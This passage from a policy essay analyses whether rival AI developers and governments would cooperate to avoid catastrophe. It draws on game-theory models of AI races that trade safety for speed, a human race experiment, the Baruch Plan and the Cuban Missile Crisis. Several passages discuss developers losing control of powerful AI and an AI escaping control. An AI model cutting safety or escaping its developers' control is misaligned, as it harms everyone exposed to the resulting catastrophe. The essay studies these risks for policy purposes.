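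Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, even when they were unsure how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Players proposed ambitious targets, pledged less than they had proposed, and paid even less.

Suppose, for example, that ten countries each decide how much to pay towards preventing a disaster that would cost each of them €50. If they know that €100 in total will prevent it, and the other nine have paid €10 each, the tenth will pay €10 to save €50. Now suppose the total needed is equally likely to be anything from €50 to €150. The average is still €100 and the disaster is just as bad, but each extra euro lowers the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. That is worth up to €5 to the ten countries together but at most 50 cents to the country that pays, so every country does best by paying nothing.

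Uncertainty about the loss harms cooperation much less. If the disaster might cost each country between €0 and €100, the tenth country still spends €10 to avoid an average loss of €50.

With the known threshold, the countries are in a coordination game, where each does best to pay if the others pay and to pay nothing if they don't. With the uncertain threshold, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by holding back whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all paid. Countries can solve a coordination game by reassuring one another, but this doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that fully trusts the others to pay still has a reason not to.

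Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups often succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide, with a sharp change at a dividing line. In the example above, the dividing line is a range €50 wide. If the threshold lies between €90 and €110, each euro paid within that range lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points and is worth €2.50, so paying makes sense again.

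*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* finds that even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold. A larger loss also helps. In the widest version of the example, every useful euro would be worth paying if a disaster cost each country more than €100. This favors the coordination argument, since a chief executive who expects to die along with everyone else has far more at stake than a student in a laboratory. But holding back in AI also means giving up far more, and the countries' choice depends on how large the loss is relative to what they give up to prevent it.

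### A race won by cutting safety

Games about paying into a fund don't capture how an AI developer can overtake its rivals by taking risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a safety level of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

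Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a disaster. The model also assumes that all the teams understand the danger, choose their safety levels once, and can't drop out.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, know each other's strength, and have an enmity of 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.4. The weaker team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the stronger team win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the weaker team doesn't try to overtake it. The chance of disaster is 60%, and the leader can't be more careful without giving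 its rival a reason to undercut it. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, the same gap would allow a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with µ set to 1, to average over all the capabilities teams might have.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
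|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The 50% for two ignorant teams comes from balancing the gain and loss from cutting safety. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(2e), which is 0.5 when µ and e are both 1.

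In the table, more teams mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. In that case, adding teams makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that cut corners. The race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing, because they learn when cutting safety would help them win.

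These results suggest that seeing the danger is not enough. Every team in the model sees it perfectly from the start, yet two bitter rivals still run a risk of at least 50% when µ is 1.

### How later models change the picture

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the competitor with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. When luck matters more, cutting safety does less to improve a competitor's chance of winning, so competitors usually take more care.

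Luck also changes the effect of knowing a rival's capability. Competitors can relax if they learn that they are far apart, but they cut safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. In one set of simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, open information was safer than private information until the race became quite decisive. At the point where this changed, a state that cut its safety by a tenth of the scale while racing an equal rival would win about 65% of the time. They treat confidence in rapid progress as a sign that a race is decisive, and there is plenty of such confidence in the AI forecasts of November 2026.

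The race in the model also becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. AI probably fits this version, since a company in second place could also lose control of a powerful system.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

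We can learn little from these models about what happens if competitors can agree to stop. A simple example shows what greater danger would change. Suppose two evenly matched countries value winning at 1, losing to the other at 0.5, disaster at 0, and a world where neither builds superintelligence at 0.6. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is the same whether one or both of them race. The table gives the value of each choice to the country making it.

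| Chance of disaster | Race while the rival races | Stop while the rival races | Race after the rival stops | Stop after the rival stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

At a 10% risk of catastrophe, both countries prefer a race to a mutual halt. At 30%, both would prefer the halt, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, neither wants to race if the other has stopped, which makes it a coordination game. With these values, the prisoner's dilemma begins at 20% and the coordination game at 40%.

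Greater danger therefore helps by first making a mutual halt better than a mutual race, and then making the halt better to keep than to break. In this example, it never makes stopping alone worthwhile. If its rival is racing, a country gets 1.5 times as much by racing too, in every row, because the danger is the same either way. Two countries could therefore agree that the risk was 60% and both keep racing.

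Some writers expect real governments to reason this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe, and he explains this as a race to move first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs behind such reasoning, arguing that supporters of racing may overestimate the prize and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

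### When self-interest is enough

A leader that slows down may lower the danger for a while, because its rival needs time to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this delay in a model of two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can go slowly enough that their AI never gets ahead of safety research.

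Invented figures can illustrate the result. Suppose each firm's profits grow five percentage points a year faster when both race than when both pace, a firm that paces alone gives up ten points of growth a year, and the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If that risk is below about 5% a year, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 5% and 10%, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 10%, permanent all-out racing breaks down, because a leader gains by easing off for a while even if its rival never does.

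This is the best theoretical support for Pichai's view that I would expect a skeptic to take seriously.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, self-interest alone leads firms to cooperate as the danger rises. But the more money is at stake, the higher the risk must be before they stop racing. If slowing down alone cost a firm 50 percentage points of growth a year, firms would stop racing only at an annual risk of roughly 40%. The model counts only the firms' own lost profits, and firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would slow down at a lower risk.

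Timing matters in this model too. Firms whose AI is already far ahead of safety research may keep racing at a level of risk that would have led them to match AI development to safety research from the start. Waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long, and their existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. This weakens the case for expecting humanity to cooperate "at some point", because the incentive to slow down may be gone by then.

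Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can develop a model in secret for months, it can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if rivals find out soon enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a related problem among firms that would stop if and only if their rivals did. When these firms cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other gives up first.

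Fudenberg and Koh thus favor transparency, while Armstrong and colleagues found that it could raise the risk. The difference comes from how competitors can use the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model they choose only once, so they can use news about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Firms that can change course, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, can use the same news to catch a rival cheating and respond, which gives both firms a reason to keep to a slower pace.

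### People playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. It analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted nine rounds on average, and the company in front at the end won 100 points. A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

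Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose Unsafe. Players chose it more often after their opponent had, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose it than those ahead. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

The rules help explain why the higher maximum risk had so little effect. The danger is severe only for players who choose Unsafe repeatedly, but against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize. At the 90% maximum, that move carries a 10% chance of losing everything, yet it still yields about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and splitting the prize.

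The experiment is weaker evidence about catastrophe than its title might suggest, because reckless players endangered only themselves. The findings about opponents and falling behind also came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play a version of the same race and found that the models tended towards extreme strategies, which is a reason for caution if governments take advice from AI during a real race.

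### How much carries over to AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before its developers lose control of it, and experts disagree far more widely than Barrett and Dannenberg's players did. A company that thinks the threshold is years away sees no benefit in pausing now. Better measurement could narrow the range of estimates. Governments could also agree on an artificial threshold, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model, and punish anyone who crossed it. The penalty would then have to motivate cooperation, as the prospect of disaster at a known threshold does in the laboratory and as trade restrictions did in the ozone treaty.

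The small number of leading developers is an advantage. If the €500 of total losses in the earlier example fell on two countries instead of ten, each euro would be worth €2.50 to the country that paid it, and both would pay even with the threshold uncertain. But the loss from an AI catastrophe would be spread over eight billion people, and the companies' own share might not be enough to restrain them.

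Companies and governments can also talk, which Milinski's players could not. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected. Cooperative players kept contributing when their group had fallen behind, but true free riders did not change their behavior. Talk seems most useful to people who already want to cooperate if others will. Even so, Barrett and Dannenberg's players could make pledges and still failed to avert catastrophe when the threshold was uncertain.

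The losers of an AI race would also suffer in a catastrophe, which should make everyone more careful. How much more careful depends on how bad leaders think it would be to come second. An American official who considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction has an enmity of 1, and the risk of a shared disaster gives that official little reason to hold back. Someone who expects to live tolerably well under a rival's lead has much more to lose from a disaster.

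AI companies often say that competition prevents them from slowing down alone. That would be true in either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, so it doesn't show which one they are in. A better test is whether they would stop if they could verify that their rivals had stopped. A company in a coordination game would agree to that and keep to it, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would agree and then look for a way to cheat.

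## The Baruch Plan: an attempt to control the atomic bomb before a crisis, 1945 to 1949

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union had a chance to stop a nuclear arms race near its start. The United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, offered to give them up eventually under an international authority. The Soviet Union proposed destroying all atomic bombs within months. Their diplomats argued at the United Nations for half a year without reaching an agreement. By 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

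The American offer is called the Baruch Plan, after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it. Its failure poses a problem for the coordination argument, because many of the conditions the argument requires were in place. Hiroshima had shown the danger, nobody disputed its cause, and four years passed before the Soviet Union tested a bomb. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI and judged the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes.

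### Warnings before and after Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr foresaw the arms race while the bomb was still a secret project. In 1944 he urged first Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on international control. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe he had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

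In September 1944 two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. They were off by only about a year. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, usually said it would take the Soviet Union twenty. President Truman and the public gave his estimate more weight, partly because people assumed that the man with the most secrets knew best. One of his reasons was that he was trying to buy up the world's uranium, but this was secret, so hardly anyone could check his reasoning.

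Most serious work on controlling the atomic bomb began only after August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made it public. In November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there could be no adequate defense against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly set it up the next month.

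The American government then needed a proposal. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, gave the problem to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. In it, they describe starting far apart and expecting only to list the options, but agreeing on a plan after seven weeks of almost full-time work.

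Acheson's committee endorsed the consultants' central idea, that an agency with only police powers over national atomic programs "offers little hope" of security. The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own all the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Any mine under national control would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would gain a large advantage.

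The plan relied partly on "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element. The consultants thought this would make the fuel very hard to use in bombs, so countries could safely run their own power stations, but they admitted that a determined country might undo the process. The State Department published the report on March 28, and it raised so many questions that Groves gathered a group of Manhattan Project scientists to assess the idea, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Denaturing has never worked as the consultants hoped.

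### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch to present the American proposal largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote their plan. On June 14, 1946, he told the United Nations commission that it had come to "make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan.

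| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The Authority owns them | Private companies can run them, under license or inspection | No international ownership |
| Punishing violators | Little emphasis | Swift and certain, with no veto | Each country punishes violations under its own laws, and the veto stays |
| First step | Sharing some knowledge, then control of raw materials | A survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
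| American bombs | Given up late, on no fixed date | Given up late, once controls are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Much of the argument was about the veto. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could block its decisions, and Baruch wanted them to give up that right in atomic matters so that no great power could shield itself from punishment. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the other countries would have to decide whether to go to war, and a veto could not stop them. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

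The order of the steps mattered more. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could make more. Washington could then abandon the process with little to lose. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union held only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

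On December 30, 1946, the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Gromyko still objected to losing the veto and would probably oppose the report in the Security Council. Everyone understood that the plan could not take effect without his support. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers.

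A fast AI takeoff might allow weeks or months rather than four years, but the political opportunity to control the bomb was also much shorter than four years. In February and March 1946, Americans learned of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Support for sharing control of the bomb fell before the Acheson-Lilienthal report was published. By June, ten months after "the first shock of horror", The Spectator (1946) was calling it a task to keep the question before the public.

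### What each side risked by going first

The US army was shrinking as troops went home, while Soviet forces stayed in eastern Europe. Many American officials therefore saw atomic weapons as the only way to deter an invasion of the west. Even discussing the plan would require sharing facts that Acheson's committee estimated could save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb program.

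Openness would also have shown how weak the American arsenal was. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. The number was so secret that even the planners did not know it, and Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners map its mines, laboratories and factories while the United States, the only atomic power, still had its bombs. Several American generals favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening it with war. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the plan or face atomic strikes on its nuclear plants. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States never launched such an attack,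 including that it did not know where the targets were. The mapping required by the plan would have helped it find them.

Neither side could fully take back such a concession. If the talks collapsed halfway, the United States could build more bombs and the Soviet Union could expel the inspectors, but Soviet physicists would keep what they had learned and the inspectors would still know where the Soviet uranium deposits were. The early steps were among the most dangerous, which made it hard for the two sides to build trust gradually by testing each other with small, safe steps.

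### Inspections that also find targets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why this problem is so common. An arms race costs both sides a fortune, so there should usually be a treaty that leaves both better off, but each side fears the other will cheat. Enough inspectors could solve that, but they may also learn where a country's defenses are thin or which buildings to bomb. Inspection therefore has to be thorough enough to catch cheating and limited enough to be safe for the country under inspection, and sometimes no level of inspection is both.

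Some invented figures show how this works in their model. Suppose keeping a treaty is worth 10 more to a country than seeing it collapse, while having a secret bomb would be worth 100 more. A secret program costs 0.5 a month and has a 2% chance of success each month. If d is the chance that inspectors catch an unfinished program in a given month, cheating does not pay as long as

10 × (0.02 + 0.98d) ≥ 100 × 0.02 − 0.5.

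The left side is the expected loss of the treaty's benefits, which end if the program succeeds or the inspectors find it. The right side is the expected gain from a month of cheating. To deter cheating, inspectors need at least a 13% chance of detecting the program each month. If the country is better at building bombs and has a 5% chance of success each month, inspectors need at least a 42% chance.

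Now suppose that any inspection with more than a 30% chance of detection would reveal so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the treaty. A treaty can then work only if the country is slow at building bombs and the chance of detection is between 13% and 30%.

Coe and Vaynman draw their Cold War evidence from 1951 onwards, when the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe apply the same idea to 1946, when it was unusually hard to design inspections that would reveal enough without exposing too much. A treaty banning all atomic bombs needed very reliable detection, because one hidden bomb matters far more in a world with no others than in one with hundreds. The Soviet Union was also a closed society with much else to hide. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would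 have given the Americans enough information without seeming to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state's existence.

One possible solution is for a neutral body to inspect countries and report only whether they are complying. The Atomic Development Authority was an early attempt at something similar, since its own international staff would have run the plants. But the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised his country's delegation, predicted in 1946 that any such body would be "in reality, probably… American". His worry was reasonable, since the CIA penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. For some nuclear treaties, satellites eased the problem by letting each side count the other's missiles.

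The trade-off probably explains only part of the failure. In Coe and Vaynman's model, concessions make the treaty worth keeping for the country that gives up arming. By mid-1946 Truman had decided that concessions were the wrong answer to an aggressive Soviet Union, and in August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Even if inspections had been perfectly safe, there might have been no treaty to verify, because neither government was offering the other enough to make a deal worthwhile.

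### Whether either side meant it

Historians disagree about how serious the two governments were. The consultants behind the Acheson-Lilienthal report seem to have believed in it, but Baruch's sincerity is harder to judge. Zaidi and Dafoe mention his pride, his wish to protect private industry and his desire to limit the damage if the Soviet Union cheated. They also cite the historian Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study from the early 1970s, calls it an "early, serious attempt", though a congressional committee had some reason to judge American diplomacy favorably.

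Truman was attracted to international control at first but lost interest within months. Baruch and his advisers thought a failed negotiation would leave the United States ahead in atomic weapons for decades, so they had no strong reason to compromise. They were relying on Groves's estimate that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. If they had accepted the scientists' shorter estimate, failure would have looked much worse.

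Many historians think Gromyko's plan was Soviet propaganda, and perhaps also a way to learn about the American program. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think a deal was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, because he knew Truman would not give up his. This is one man's memory, and it partly blames the Americans, but it fits what Stalin did.

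The historian Vladislav Zubok has suggested that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. A 2026 book by Vaynman lends this some support. She argues, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty caused by a change of leader can open the way to arms control. Zaidi and Dafoe also think agreement would have required something this drastic, and doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have been enough.

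I think the two governments' sincerity matters less than it first appears. Even if both were sincere, the Americans would have wanted proof before they disarmed, and the Soviets would have feared giving that proof to a country with atomic bombs, so their opening offers might have looked much the same. Later concessions would have shown sincerity, but Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that neither side "budged an inch" in the six months after Baruch's speech.

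### Do leaders need a warning shot?

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to do little until a disaster forces them to act. In an August 2026 post called "Warning Shots: A Theory", the AI researcher David Scott Krueger argues that they are comparing AI with the wrong kind of danger. After disasters like Chernobyl and September 11, politicians responded to public anger, but their own lives had not clearly been at stake beforehand, so they could wait. He expects them to take AI as seriously as a possible war once they realise it could kill them too. He thinks nuclear weapons may be the best comparison, because governments grasped their power before seeing an explosion, and both superpowers then said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament and differed only over the details.

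The early nuclear years support the first half of this claim. The United States spent heavily on the bomb based on physicists' calculations, and Bohr, Bush and Conant all predicted an arms race before the first test. Leaders can therefore act on an unfamiliar danger while it is still theoretical. They can also take radical ideas seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that a government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history officially proposed giving it up.

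However, governments used their early understanding to build the bomb. The American effort to control it only gathered pace after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which served as a warning shot for everyone outside the project. Secrecy explains some of the delay, since few people had known the weapon existed. Even after the destruction of two cities, the superpowers did not reach an agreement. They disagreed on questions that made up most of the problem, including who would disarm first, who would inspect whom and what would happen to a country that cheated.

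The claim about personal danger also fits 1946 poorly. American leaders had the only bombs and expected to keep that advantage for years, so the weapon did not yet threaten them. Stalin did not appear to fear it much either, and thought he could catch up or rely on his larger army. Each side feared the other more than it feared an arms race. Ordinary Americans reasoned similarly. In September 1945, about 70% opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% expected other countries to build one soon.

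Krueger could fairly reply that AI is different, because an AI that escaped its developers' control would threaten its own country first, while an atomic bomb in an American warehouse was no danger to Washington. A leader who believed this would have a reason to hold back that Truman lacked. But that danger is harder to believe in than the bomb's. The destruction of Hiroshima was plain to see, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe point out that accidents with AI can seem subtle or fantastic in advance. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) notes that many people are waiting for more evidence before they support a halt, partly because the harm AI does today is much smaller than the harm it might do later. A leader who is unsure about losing control of AI, but quite sure that a rival is catching up, is in much the same position as Truman.

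Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences, most of which make AI look harder to control. Private companies build it, civilian businesses all over the world use it, and it has no equivalent of a uranium mine that would be easy to watch without disrupting industry. Additional nuclear weapons also add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, but nobody has found a similar point beyond which more capable AI would stop being useful. But Zaidi and Dafoe also thought in 2021 that the great powers knew far more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and had less directly opposed interests.

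They warn against reading too much into the outcome, since it happened only once and one large shock could have changed it. More practically, they suggest looking for officials who have little to lose if they fail. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was in that position when he made his boldest case for international control just before he retired. In AI policy, Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a more modest lesson, that a single monopoly over a dangerous technology may be less feasible than narrower, targeted enforcement. The United Nations dissolved its atomic commission in 1952, and five years later governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, which owned no mines and began with partial measures.

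## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the treaties that followed

People who expect governments to cooperate once a danger is close enough most often cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, the United States demanded their removal, and for 13 days either government could have started a nuclear war. They avoided one, and within ten months they had signed two agreements meant to make such a war less likely. The two governments had reached no agreement in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union hoped to catch up, but by 1962 each could destroy the other's cities.

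### How the leaders reached a deal

President Kennedy learned of the missiles on October 16 and kept the news secret for six days while a small group of advisers argued over what to do. Many of them first favored an air strike. When Kennedy told the public on October 22, he had settled on a naval blockade, which also gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to think. Robert Kennedy said they would have acted more aggressively in a one-day crisis, which fits this shift away from an air strike.

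Messages between Moscow and Washington moved slowly. On October 26 Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and his letter took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Before Kennedy answered it, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer. On the evening of October 27, his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. Khrushchev announced his acceptance over the radio the next morning because that was faster than a diplomatic cable.

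A private channel let Kennedy make a concession that Congress and his allies might have blocked. Baruch had lost that freedom in 1946 by taking a public stand on the veto. But because the concession was secret, Americans heard only half of the deal, and many wrongly concluded that firmness alone had worked.

The deal was also unusually easy to carry out. Only two governments had to act, and each mostly had to undo something it had recently done. Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba, but the United States could photograph the launch sites from the air and count the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships.

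### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines sailed to the Caribbean that October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. American warships tracked the submarines and dropped small practice depth charges to signal them to surface. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, has reconstructed what happened on one submarine, B-59, from Soviet officers' recollections.

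B-59 surfaced on the night of October 27 to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it, shone searchlights at the crew and fired more than 300 shells past the boat. The lights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who thought war had begun. He called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

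Some of this is uncertain. Arkhipov gave only one known public account, in 1997, in which he left out his own role and said the captain could have ordered the dive. The officers who said that Savitsky called for the torpedo had not witnessed the exchange on the tower. The popular version, in which Arkhipov casts the deciding vote against a launch, is more definite than this evidence supports. It is also unclear how Washington would have responded to a nuclear explosion at sea.

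Other events that day were outside the leaders' control. An American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and the fighters that took off from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear-tipped missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow.

By October 27 Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a way out, so much of the remaining danger came from forces they had already sent into contact with each other. This is a problem for the coordination argument, because the alarm that eventually led them to cooperate first led them to put nuclear-armed crews on alert. A frightened captain could have started a war while the two leaders were still exchanging letters.

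### What the scare produced

Three agreements usually get credit as products of the crisis. Governments had proposed all of them beforehand.

| Agreement | Proposed before the crisis by | Signed | Time after the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | Both governments, in 1962 | June 20, 1963 | 8 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | The United States, from 1959 | August 5, 1963 | 9 months |
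| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland, from 1958 | July 1, 1968 | 5 years and 8 months |

The hotline shows most clearly how the crisis made both governments willing to settle for a small part of what they had been demanding. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department history, traces the idea to the American disarmament plan of April 1962 and to Soviet amendments that July. Both plans covered general disarmament, which neither side expected soon, and the Soviet Union would not separate better communications from the rest. Six weeks after the crisis, the United States suggested taking up such measures one at a time.

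The U.S.-Soviet communication link opened on August 30, 1963 (Parks, 2023, *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*). The two governments installed teletype machines, not a red telephone, and connected them by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the link to prevent the Soviet Union from misreading the movements of an American fleet.

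A hotline is about the easiest agreement rivals can make, because it costs little, reveals no military secrets and gives neither side a reason to cheat. The same is true of the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China are planning. A hotline would have saved Kennedy and Khrushchev hours of waiting on October 26, but it wouldn't have helped Savitsky, who had no way to ask Moscow whether the war had started.

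### Why the test ban left out underground tests

The campaign for a test ban began with an earlier scare in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, almost twice what its designers expected. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of the crew. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how fear of fallout then spread around the world. It also cites a 2001 government study which tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

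In August 1958 the Americans offered to stop testing for a year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. All three nuclear powers, which then included Britain, rushed to test more weapons in the remaining weeks. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin, and the superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The pause showed that rivals can stop testing for a time without inspectors, but nothing held them to it once relations worsened.

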